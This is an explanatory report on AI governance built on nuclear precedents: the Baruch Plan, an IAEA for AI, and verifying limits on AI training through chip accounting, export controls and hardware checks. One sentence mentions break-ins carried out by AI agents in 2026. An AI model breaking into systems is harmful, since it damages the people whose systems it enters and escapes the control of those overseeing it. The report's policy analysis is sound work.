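In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across most tasks. The details were closer to ordinary procurement than to the government monopoly on atomic energy created in 1946. The commission wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, which would have stayed private, and it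 wanted the Pentagon to give AI projects its highest priority for supplies.

No such program has followed. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order that compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The mission combines the national laboratories' data and supercomputers to speed up scientific research with AI. Some of these laboratories date from the Manhattan Project. Private companies are partners, but the mission doesn't put their most advanced models under government control.

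People who favor state control argue that an elected government, not a company board, should decide what to do with a powerful weapon. The scientists who lobbied for a civilian commission in 1946 argued similarly that generals should not make such decisions. A second argument for state control is that a government with the only project could slow it down without worrying about a domestic competitor. The nuclear record counts against this. The American arsenal grew from a handful of bombs in 1945 to more than 31,000 warheads in 1967, all under a state monopoly. The government also created its own competition by founding a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952.

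State ownership did not guarantee careful work either. In December 1949 Hanford released radioactive iodine over the surrounding area in a secret test of methods for detecting Soviet plutonium plants, and the public learned of it only in 1986. The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, until Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate agency. A government that builds the most powerful AI would have the same conflict of interest, and secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to notice.

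A national project might end the domestic race but make the foreign one worse. The 2013 race model gives a rough idea of the trade-off, in the version where each team knows only its own capability. Replacing five companies that feel moderate enmity (0.5) with two governments that see each other's victory as a disaster (enmity of 1) lowers the chance of an AI disaster from 58 to 50 percent if skill matters only slightly more than cutting corners (µ = 1.5). If skill matters much more (µ = 5), the chance rises from about 1 to about 5 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed deterrence by sabotage, opposed a Manhattan Project for AI partly because they thought China would see it and respond.

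The practical obstacles to government control of advanced AI are money and expertise. The Pentagon accounted for 40 percent of American research and development spending in 1987 and less than 20 percent by 2013, according to figures that Leung cites. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion (somewhat over $30 billion in today's money), while in January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to invest $500 billion in data centers over four years. Congress could find such sums in an emergency, but the government would still need the companies' staff. It could get them by contract without buying the companies, as it did with DuPont and the University of California. If Washington ever takes control of advanced AI, it would probably start this way.

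### What a handful of cases can show

Leung's model only partly fits her three cases. Four of the seven relationships it predicts appeared in all of them, including the state's growing dependence on companies and its attempts to stop them from spreading the technology abroad. The public turned against companies for selling to the government only in cryptography, and researchers clashed with companies over ethics only in biotechnology. These two conflicts made AI look unusual in 2018, when Google's employees forced the company out of Project Maven.

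Even agreement across three cases is limited evidence. If a pattern holds for half of all technologies, three cases picked at random will all show it one time in eight. Leung did not pick hers at random. She required technologies that had already gone from basic research to a mature commercial industry, which excluded any that a government kept to itself. Her finding that companies take over as a technology matures is therefore partly a result of how she chose her cases. The state kept control longest in the nuclear case, which she dropped for a different reason.

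The cases are also not independent, since all three are American and the end of the Cold War affected the two defense technologies at about the same time. Leung used the cases to refine the model as well as to test it, so a good fit was likely. The starting date matters too. She classed aerospace as defense-first and dated its first phase from 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. A history that began with the Wright brothers, who built their airplane with their own money, might have classed it differently. Allen and Chan's cases raise similar problems, since they chose four technologies that they already knew had changed national security.

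Leung acknowledged much of this, calling her predictions conservative by design and naming developments that could upset them. AI companies might become richer than any before them, rivalry with China might let the state organize industry more tightly than before, and AI researchers might prove unusually united. Each would shift power to a different group, so almost any outcome could count as an exception. Such judgments are also hard to make in advance. When Leung rated candidate technologies in 2019, she put the security relevance of microprocessors at "Low", but three years later advanced chips were at the center of American policy on AI and China.

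## The Baruch Plan and the atomic energy agency as models for AI

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the American government control of atomic energy at home. That same year, the government proposed handing the most dangerous atomic work in every country, including its own, to an international body, an arrangement then called international control. The proposal failed, and the body that eventually followed, the IAEA, was much weaker. AI governance researchers have studied both the proposal and the IAEA as possible models.

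### From Bohr's memorandum to the United Nations

Niels Bohr argued for international control of atomic energy to Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt that August. His July 1944 memorandum to Roosevelt called for talks on control with the Soviet Union while it was still allied with the United States and Britain. In a later letter to the United Nations, published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Bohr wrote that the common danger offered "quite unique opportunities to bridge international divergences". He did not explain how control would work.

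Roosevelt and Churchill turned Bohr down. On September 19, 1944, they agreed to keep the bomb secret and to make enquiries about his activities, in a note reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). Accounts differ on how far Bohr had persuaded Roosevelt when they met. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), who study the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about AI and other technologies, conclude in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that Bohr mostly made the president suspect him of being a security risk.

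Other American officials came to the idea by different routes. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and the chemist James Conant warned that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet Union did so in five. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, at first wanted to trade atomic information for a freer political system in the Soviet Union, but by September 1945, just before he retired, he was proposing a simple covenant between the great powers. Secretary of State James Byrnes took a hard line until he found that the bomb was not helping him negotiate with Moscow.

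In November 1945 Bush suggested that countries first share basic science and then admit inspectors, with the United States converting its bombs to peaceful uses last. Byrnes took a version of this plan to Moscow in December, and Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission to study the question.

### Why the consultants wanted ownership

In January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, to prepare the American position. The committee gave most of the work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. Robert Oppenheimer taught the others how atomic energy worked and drafted most of the text. In March the group proposed what became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946).

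The consultants thought it unrealistic to rely on a promise not to use atomic weapons, even with inspectors to check on it, according to the text of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* on Atomic Archive. A plant making fuel for power stations could also make it for bombs. If every country could own such plants, inspectors would have to follow all the material and guess what each government intended. Rivals would also keep competing for ore and plants, because whoever had the most would be ahead if the agreement collapsed. If no country could own such a plant, an inspector who found one would have found a violation, whatever its owner said it was for.

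The consultants therefore wanted an Atomic Development Authority to own or lease the world's uranium and thorium and to run every dangerous plant itself. Countries could still operate power reactors, which the authority would license, inspect and supply with fuel. The authority would also do research, including on weapons, because its staff would have to be among the leading experts in the field to recognize a new route to the bomb.

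The plan included a safeguard in case it collapsed. The authority would spread its plants among several countries in a "strategic balance". If a government seized the plants on its territory, the other countries would know at once, and they would have comparable plants of their own. But this meant building plants in the Soviet Union that it could not yet build itself. In a passage that Atomic Archive reproduces, the consultants conceded that any plan of international control would probably end the American monopoly sooner, though they thought it would end anyway.

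The plan's technical basis was weaker. The consultants hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope that would make it useless for bombs. They admitted that a country with enough skill could reverse the process. Other scientists criticized the idea, and it never worked as hoped. The plan also depended on uranium being rare, but by the 1950s prospectors had found so much that controlling the mines was no longer practical, according to Summerscales's *The Race to Nonproliferation* (2026). The consultants also left open whether the authority would destroy the American bombs or keep them.

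### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's answer

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's plan. The version he presented on June 14, 1946, differed from the consultants' plan in four ways.

Baruch added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. He also wanted to remove the veto from atomic matters, because any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council could otherwise use it to block its own punishment for breaking the agreement. Acheson and other critics thought the veto didn't matter, because if a great power broke the agreement, the others could go to war whether or not it used its veto. Soviet officials cared about the veto because most members of the Security Council sided with the United States, which the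 Soviets feared would use the new authority against them.

Baruch also wanted a survey of Soviet resources as a first step, while the United States revealed nothing comparable. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its scientific progress and its uranium deposits, and that Baruch was asking to see both. The United States could leave the agreement after the survey, having given up little, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a hidden American veto. Finally, Baruch gave private companies a larger role in mining and refining.

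Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a plan that reversed the order of steps.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous plants** | The authority owns and runs them | The authority owns or manages them | Countries keep them |
| **Uranium mines** | The authority owns or leases them | Companies may run them under supervision | Countries keep them |
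| **First steps** | Countries share information gradually | The authority surveys raw materials | Countries ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months |
| **American bombs** | The United States gives them up last | The United States gives them up once controls are in place | The United States gives them up at the start |
| **Violations** | Other countries get a warning and have plants of their own | Swift punishment without a veto | Each country punishes violators under its own laws, and the veto stays |

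Washington could not accept Gromyko's plan, because the United States would have had to give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Historians doubt that Moscow expected Washington to agree. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda, and the Soviet Union also hoped to learn about the American program.

Wu describes a scientific committee that studied whether control was technically feasible while the diplomats argued. The scientists found no technical reason why control would be impossible, but the diplomats were arguing about who would have to trust whom first. At the end of December 1946, ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet abstention amounted to a veto, since international control was pointless without the Soviet Union.

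### What Zaidi and Dafoe learned from the failure

Zaidi and Dafoe are surprised that the proposal got as far as it did. They credit the shock of the bomb, a terrible war that had discredited ordinary politics, the founding of new bodies such as the United Nations, and the prestige of the atomic scientists. They conclude that at such moments a government can adopt ideas that would normally look naive. They also note that Stimson and Byrnes both pushed for international control when they were about to retire or had lost influence, and suggest that people who want ambitious policies should look for officials who are leaving office.

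Support for international control did not last. Baruch and other hard-headed officials backed it only if the United States gave up little, and lost interest once Moscow refused. News of Soviet atomic spies in February 1946 turned much of the public against sharing. By 1947 even Oppenheimer was urging the government to withdraw from the talks. The simultaneous fight over the Atomic Energy Act also weakened support by taking up the scientists' time and dividing politicians over atomic policy along party lines.

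Secrecy also distorted American decisions. General Groves of the Manhattan Project usually said that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb. His estimate relied partly on a secret American effort to buy up the world's best uranium, so few people could check his reasoning, and Truman believed him. Bush, Conant and Szilárd had made much shorter estimates, but secrecy rules kept them from arguing their case. Military planners also knew too little, and their January 1946 war plan called for 196 atomic bombs, though the country had about seven by the end of that year.

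Some of these lessons, such as building broad coalitions and expecting policymakers to muddle through, would fit almost any negotiation. The lesson about secrecy is more specific and applies to AI. If only a company's staff and a few officials know how fast its systems are improving, a confident insider could mislead a government about how much time it has.

### Was the failure inevitable?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes. One cause was a conflict between openness and safety. Inspectors thorough enough to rule out a secret Soviet bomb program would also have learned where the Soviet plants were. American planners lacked good intelligence on Soviet targets, and some generals were arguing for a preventive war, so secrecy was one of the Soviet Union's main protections.

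Neither side wanted an agreement enough. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home and relied on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Its officials expected to stay ahead and did not worry much about an arms race. Stalin had committed to building a bomb after Hiroshima, months before Baruch presented his plan, and he opposed admitting foreign inspectors. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

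Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better-informed officials or clearer procedures would have saved international control. They think it would have taken a much larger change, such as Stalin's death in 1945, equal military strength on both sides, or leaders who were far more worried about the arms race. But they warn that this is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome, and they advise readers to learn more from how people formed beliefs and made choices than from how events ended. Their claim that Stalin would have refused any plan is less secure than their claims about Washington, because they had less evidence on Soviet decisions than on American ones.

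Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND (2025) give a simpler explanation. They argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and conclude that rivals will not consider an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. Summerscales offers some support, reporting that the Soviets showed cautious interest in the consultants' plan but rejected Baruch's immediately. Oppenheimer also later called Baruch's version "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

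The RAND explanation is probably incomplete. A fairer American offer in 1946 was probably necessary but not enough, because Stalin had committed early to building the bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also complicates the RAND lesson, since almost every country has joined it even though it lets only five members keep nuclear weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty was possible because the two superpowers could each destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. Other countries also got something in return, including help with nuclear power. An unequal agreement can work if it offers the weaker countries enough, but the Soviet Union in 1946 was strong enough to refuse and build its own bomb. China is in a similar position on AI.

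### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the most powerful AI projects would probably need "something like" an IAEA. They described an international authority that could inspect AI systems, require audits, and restrict how companies deploy them. CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea.

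The IAEA grew out of Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" proposal to share nuclear technology with countries that promised not to build weapons. It inspects what countries own, the method the consultants had rejected. The authority proposed in 1946 would instead have owned the world's uranium and run its dangerous plants. Carl Robichaud of Longview Philanthropy told CyberScoop that most members join for "carrots" such as help with cancer treatment and power stations.

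The agency's inspection powers depend on what each country has accepted. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must open all their nuclear material to inspection, but the five recognized nuclear powers do not have to. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons program, partly at a site they visited regularly. The agency then drew up a stricter agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places, but each country decides whether to sign it.

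The IAEA cannot punish violations. Its board reports them to the Security Council, where the veto that Baruch wanted to remove still applies. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993 and, after announcing its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006. On June 12, 2025, the board found that Iran had violated its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites soon afterward, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency.

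These cases partly support the consultants' doubts about inspection. But few countries have built the bomb, and Robichaud points out that the system began weak and improved after its failures. These improvements took decades, and an AI agency might have less time.

### Objections to the model

Ian Stewart, a specialist in nuclear nonproliferation, argued in 2023 that the IAEA is a poor model for AI. Hatz summarizes two of his reasons: AI is digital and hard to detect, and private organizations do much of the research. In 2024, Harry Law and Lewis Ho similarly argued that it is hard to monitor software that changes quickly and exists in many places, and they thought it would be wrong to copy any single institution. Other critics doubted that an international agency could keep up with the technology, or that governments would accept one without a disaster like Hiroshima.

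Robichaud questioned whether the IAEA's bargain would work for AI. A country that wants nuclear power needs outside help to build reactors, while anyone with an internet connection can use many AI systems. He saw no obvious market failure for an agency to fix. Paul Scharre answered that countries could get easier access to very capable models for purposes such as scientific research if they accepted limits on dangerous uses. This bargain works only if the best models stay under control, because one leak could give everybody the model without the limits.

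Trager raised a more basic objection, telling CyberScoop that great powers have never agreed to limit a technology they considered very important for their security and could not replace with other weapons. The Baruch Plan fits this pattern, since neither government saw a substitute for the bomb. The later missile treaties fit too, because each side kept other ways to retaliate. An AI agreement would therefore be easier to reach on a narrow capability that militaries can do without than on the most powerful systems as a whole.

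Advocates of an agency answered some of these objections by borrowing only parts of the IAEA. They combined its inspections with the expert assessments of the UN's climate panel, the joint research of the physics laboratory CERN, or the safety standards of civil aviation. Helen Toner agreed that the debate might be ahead of its time, but noted that people who want controls now are asking to skip the disaster that usually comes before a treaty. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 made the risk less theoretical, though they were not on the scale of Hiroshima.

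Better inspection would not fix another weakness in the comparison. The IAEA mainly checks countries without nuclear weapons, while the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own arsenals through separate treaties. Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States and China, so an agency that treated those two countries as the IAEA treats the nuclear powers would have little authority over the most dangerous work.

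### Reviving international control

The Atomic Development Authority would have applied to the strongest countries as well. Emery-Xu and co-authors returned to that idea in a 2024 paper on governing advanced AI. Hatz reports that they acknowledged it would involve a loss of sovereignty and had no modern precedent, but thought that new technologies might require solutions as ambitious as those proposed in 1946.

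They also described a less drastic option called "NPT+", after the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A limited number of countries would have advanced AI and follow norms on its use, and other countries would share the benefits. Critics say such clubs make the gap between rich and poor countries permanent, as many governments say the original treaty did. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", also from 2024, proposed a similar exchange. Members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and jointly restrict other countries' access to what they need to build it.

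In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published a full draft agreement to stop the development of superintelligence until it could proceed safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited how much computing power anyone could use to train an AI system. Members would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the limits harder to check. MIRI's researchers admitted that governments did not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

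The MIRI draft is stricter about knowledge than the 1946 plan. Oppenheimer and his colleagues expected that under international control "there will no longer be secrets about atomic energy". They could accept this because nobody can make a bomb without uranium or a similar material, however much they know. In AI, better algorithms can reduce the hardware developers need, so a limit on hardware alone would weaken as research advanced. A ban on research would be much harder for governments to enforce than a limit on hardware, and researchers would have good reason to resent it.

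Governments have so far agreed to much less. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, neither of which has the power to inspect. A month later more than 200 prominent people, including several Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. In 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents, but it doesn't limit what either country may build.

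If the United States and China negotiated limits, they would face Baruch's problem of who reveals what first. Both would probably have to begin by declaring their large data centers. Newspapers, investor reports and local planning records already describe many of the American ones, so Washington would learn more from the exchange than Beijing, even if both declared on the same day. China would probably want something in return, such as looser controls on chip exports, which would mean Washington giving up part of its lead.

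## Computing power compared with fissile material

If the United States and China declared their large data centers, each would want to check the other's list. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem since the 1960s, and they handle it by tracking uranium and plutonium. Researchers who wanted verifiable limits on AI looked for something inspectors could count in the same way, and most chose the specialized chips used to train AI models.

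### Why inspectors follow the material

Getting fissile material is the hardest step in building a nuclear bomb. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes designing and assembling the bomb as relatively simple. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while weapon designers want about 90 percent. The same centrifuges can produce both. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, but extracting it requires a separate plant.

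The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets countries without nuclear weapons keep both kinds of plant if they report their nuclear material and accept IAEA safeguards. It also bars members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to countries that don't accept those safeguards.

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity", the amount that might be enough for one bomb, as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics say a skilled country could build one with an eighth to a half of that. The agency aims to detect missing material before anyone can finish a weapon, so it inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on how close the material is to being usable in a bomb.

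### How the accounts work

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 45 kg. It should end the year with 95 kg. Inspectors count the containers, weigh them, measure their radiation and send some samples to a laboratory. Someone diverting plutonium could take a lot from a few containers or a little from many, so inspectors make quick measurements of many containers and precise measurements of a random few. They put seals and cameras on stored material so they don't have to remeasure it each time. For the most sensitive material, the International Atomic Energy Agency aims for at least a 90 percent chance of detecting a diversion.

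Measurement is never exact, and even small errors matter at large plants. If a plant handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year, an error of 1 percent is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Cameras, seals and checks on the building's layout have to compensate for these errors.

Baker found no case of a country trying to divert a significant quantity from a facility under these safeguards. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria instead built secret facilities, which inspectors did not notice. Even under the stricter agreement that followed the Iraqi case, the IAEA depends heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret facilities. In its report for 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 countries with the stricter agreement had undeclared activities. Inspectors are therefore much better at checking declared activities than at finding undeclared ones, and a system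 for counting chips would probably have the same weakness.

### From Hwang to the export controls

Tim Hwang of the MIT Media Lab was among the first to suggest governing AI through its hardware. In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he argued that chip production is more centralized and easier to monitor than software or data, and named export controls as one tool. He also warned that the opportunity might not last, because new methods could reduce the need for computing power, and developers who feared losing access to chips would have a reason to look for such methods.

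In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of both the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Lennart Heim of GovAI told CyberScoop that this amounted to the US government governing AI, and that chips offered "the best" governance available, though not ideal. Robert Trager was more skeptical. According to the same article, China built atomic and hydrogen bombs despite export controls.

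The nuclear rules and the chip rules both restrict an input, but only the nuclear rules let buyers qualify for it. A country can buy reactor fuel if it accepts inspectors, whereas in 2022 no Chinese company could get the best chips by promising peaceful use and accepting inspections. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, hoped verification could change this. If Washington and Beijing agreed on acceptable uses and could check for violations, Washington might be able to relax the controls.

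The 2022 rule also showed how hard it is to define what to control. It applied to chips that both calculated and communicated with other chips above certain speeds. Nvidia, the leading designer, lowered its chips' communication speed and kept selling to China until Washington tightened the rule a year later.

### What a large training run needs

Governments have so far usually set limits on AI by counting the arithmetic operations in a training run. President Biden's 2023 order and California's 2025 law both used a threshold of 10^26 operations, and the European Union uses 10^25.

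Suppose a developer wants to finish a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days, using chips that can do 10^15 operations a second. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, is about that fast. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they average 35 percent of their top speed.

- Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds.
- In that time each chip does 10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000, or about 2.7 × 10^21 operations.
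- The run therefore needs 10^26 / (2.7 × 10^21), or about 37,000 chips.

Nvidia sells H100s in servers of eight that weigh about 130 kg and draw up to 10.2 kilowatts. The developer would need about 4,600 servers, weighing 600 tonnes and drawing 47 megawatts before cooling. A training run of this size is much harder to hide than uranium or an enrichment plant. A suitcase could hold 25 kg of uranium-235, and Western governments did not expose the enrichment plant Iran built inside a mountain until 2009.

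### How inspectors could catch a forbidden run

Inspectors can't learn what happens inside a data center just by finding it. Shavit proposed a way for them to find out without reading the company's code or data.

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software pauses it and copies the part of the model in its memory. It stores a short digital fingerprint of the copy.
2. The company keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
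3. Inspectors pick chips at random by serial number, check them for tampering and read the fingerprints. The company then has to show that its records would have produced them.
4. Governments track chips from the factory onward, so that nobody can train a model on chips the inspectors don't know about.

Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. If a company used 37,000 of its million chips, each randomly chosen chip has a 3.7 percent chance of having taken part. Checking 62 chips gives inspectors a 90 percent chance of finding at least one that did, provided that each chip recorded a fingerprint during the run.

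Searching the whole world takes far more checks. Shavit assumed a global stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To catch any run of 10^25 operations within a month of its end, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the IAEA's 280 at the time. The number of inspectors needed grows in proportion to the world's chips and shrinks in proportion to the size of the run. With ten times as many chips, catching the same run would take more than 2,000 inspectors, but catching one ten times larger would take about 230.

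Baker, working as a contractor for OpenAI's policy researchers, examined whether governments would accept such a system by comparing the likely objections with those that negotiators had overcome in nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union had told each other where their missile bases were, which is at least as sensitive as the address of a data center. Under New START, Russian inspectors counted the warheads on an American missile while a soft cover hid their design. Baker roughly estimated that interruptions to data centers would cost at most about three times as large a share of the world economy as interruptions to nuclear plants.

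Shavit concluded that the foreseeable problems would be manageable if governments had affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and if they started with a limited inspection system that they could strengthen later. The nuclear record supports starting with limited inspections. The first IAEA safeguards covered only research reactors, and the superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. But the record can't show whether the chip checks are achievable, because nuclear inspectors never had to find out what a general-purpose machine had been calculating. Shavit acknowledged that inspectors could not reliably tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling, so some chips would have to be exempt.

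### Chips beside uranium

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the fullest case for governing AI through chips. They argued that chips can be detected and counted, that sellers can deny them to a buyer, and that very few companies make them. They tested the comparison with uranium in an appendix.

| | Fissile material | AI chips |
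|---|---|---|
| **Scarcity** | Hard to make, and a bomb needs only kilograms | Hard to make, but companies sell millions a year, and a large training run needs tens of thousands |
| **Detectability** | Gives off radiation, which border checks can pick up | Give off no radiation, but a large cluster needs a lot of power and cooling |
| **Concentration of supply** | Several countries enrich uranium, and 6 to 59 manufacturers make each kind of sensitive equipment | Some steps in production depend on a single company |
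| **Civilian demand** | Large for reactor fuel, tiny for weapons-grade material | Very large for the same chips that train the most powerful models |
| **Copying the finished product** | Every bomb needs its own material | Anyone who has a model's files can copy them for almost nothing |

Sastry and colleagues point out that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium. Chips process data as centrifuges process uranium, and the trained model corresponds to the enriched product. The IAEA can measure uranium's enrichment from a sample, but inspectors have no equivalent test for a trained model. Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check for themselves, while no agreed method can show in advance whether an AI system will do harm. The number of operations used in training is a rough substitute for such a test, since a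 model that predicts the weather and one that finds software flaws could take the same amount of computing.

Civilian demand also makes chips harder to control than the uranium comparison implies. Hardly anyone outside the military needs uranium enriched to 90 percent, so limiting it does little economic harm. Civilian customers do want the best chips. Chips are in this way like industrial chemicals, many of which go into both ordinary products and poison gas. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as another precedent, since its inspectors monitor the ingredients of weapons as well as the weapons.

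Chips have two advantages over fissile material for arms control. Each chip has a serial number and stays in one piece, so inspectors can count chips exactly, without the measurement errors of a plutonium plant. Chips also go out of date in a few years, while plutonium-239 takes 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity. If governments began tracking every new chip today, the untracked ones would matter less each year.

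The most serious difference, shown in the last row of the table, is that someone with moderate skill can copy and use a released model without the computing power that went into training it. Sastry and colleagues cite research showing that access to weapon designs, by contrast, has often not been enough for a country to build a bomb.

### Training with fewer chips

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no input comparable to plutonium, partly because better algorithms can replace hardware. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, the number of chips required in the example would fall from 37,000 to about 4,600 in two years.

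DeepSeek's recent history supports the critics. The company reported that it trained V3, the basis of the reasoning model it released in January 2025, in about two months on 2,048 H800s, the slowed-down chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rule. These figures cover only the final training run, not earlier experiments or the company's other hardware.

Better algorithms also help the owners of large clusters, who can use them to train stronger models. Limits on computing power can therefore delay the spread of a capability without preventing it. Sastry and colleagues accept this and suggest that governments use the delay to prepare. That is reasonable if the danger comes from the newest capabilities. But if a fixed capability is dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, the limit has to keep falling until it covers ordinary laboratories. MIRI's draft treaty already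 requires monitoring of clusters more powerful than 16 H100s, which is two servers.

Developers might also spread a training run over many small sites. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model over the internet on machines in five countries. The run used at most 112 H100 chips at a time, and the model had 10 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Slow connections between sites are less of an obstacle for a large company or a government with its own cables. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked data centers in Wisconsin and Georgia to work on the same training jobs. Inspectors would therefore have to track chips as well as count buildings above a certain size.

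### Smuggled chips and copied models

Smugglers have already moved enough chips for a large training run. CNAS researchers estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024. Their middle estimate of 140,000 is almost four times the number in the worked example, though the chips probably went to many buyers. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that exported or tried to export $160 million of Nvidia chips. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which a count of chips at the border would miss.

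Chip smuggling shows that buyers can evade a sales ban when nobody checks on the chips afterward. AI Frontiers treats it as evidence that governments can't control chips the way they control uranium, but it is weaker evidence for that than it seems, because nobody keeps accounts of chips. Sellers need a license, but no inspector routinely visits the buyer a year later to see whether the chips are still there. Baker's plan would add random checks of serial numbers at data centers and warehouses, monitoring at the factories, and a requirement to report every move. Smuggling also makes it harder to start keeping accounts later, since inspectors would not know how many chips were already missing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists this problem among its open questions and adds that some chips may be in sensitive military facilities.

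An accounting system like the one used for fissile material would not recover a model after its release. DeepSeek published the weights of its January 2025 reasoning model (the numbers that store what the model learned in training), and a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips can run it. A developer can also avoid some of the cost of training by using a stronger model's answers as training data, as Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing.

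Chips still limit how much anyone can do with a copy of a model. One server can answer some questions, but running a million AI agents around the clock would take a large data center. Controlling chips therefore does little to stop a criminal who needs one answer, but more to limit a government or company that wants to run a model on a huge scale.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that restricting access to models may undermine safety, but supports safeguards built into chips as one layer of protection among several.

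### Export policy since 2025

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a chip export rule that came closer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty than anything before it. Close allies could buy chips freely, and most other countries faced caps, though companies that met security standards could get more. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a treaty version called the Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would export large quantities of the best chips only to countries that an international agency had found to be following its safeguards.

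*Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed deterrence by sabotage, recommended in March 2025 that governments treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. American policy moved the other way. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China in return for 25 percent of the revenue, and the Commerce Department changed its licensing rules in January 2026. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. A government that saw chips as equivalent to bomb material would not sell them to its main rival for a share of the revenue. Washington has treated them more like other valuable military technology, which it restricts or sells depending on what it can get in return.

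### Checks that both sides could trust

Research on verification has continued regardless. Some methods need no changes to the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one, power accounting, in which inspectors compare a site's electricity use with what its declared chips should draw. If a site declares 20,000 H100s, its servers should need at most about 26 megawatts, so a reading of 47 megawatts would suggest thousands of undeclared chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of checks, from security features inside chips to protection for whistleblowers, so that a violator would have to get past all of them.

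Other methods need new hardware. One proposal, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), would put each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks whether the chip is used according to agreed rules. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes this as a way to verify compliance while keeping the owner's work private. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sorts the growing list of mechanisms, but most of them have not been tested against an adversary with a government's resources. Shavit noted that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, so his plan includes inspectors who look for damage.

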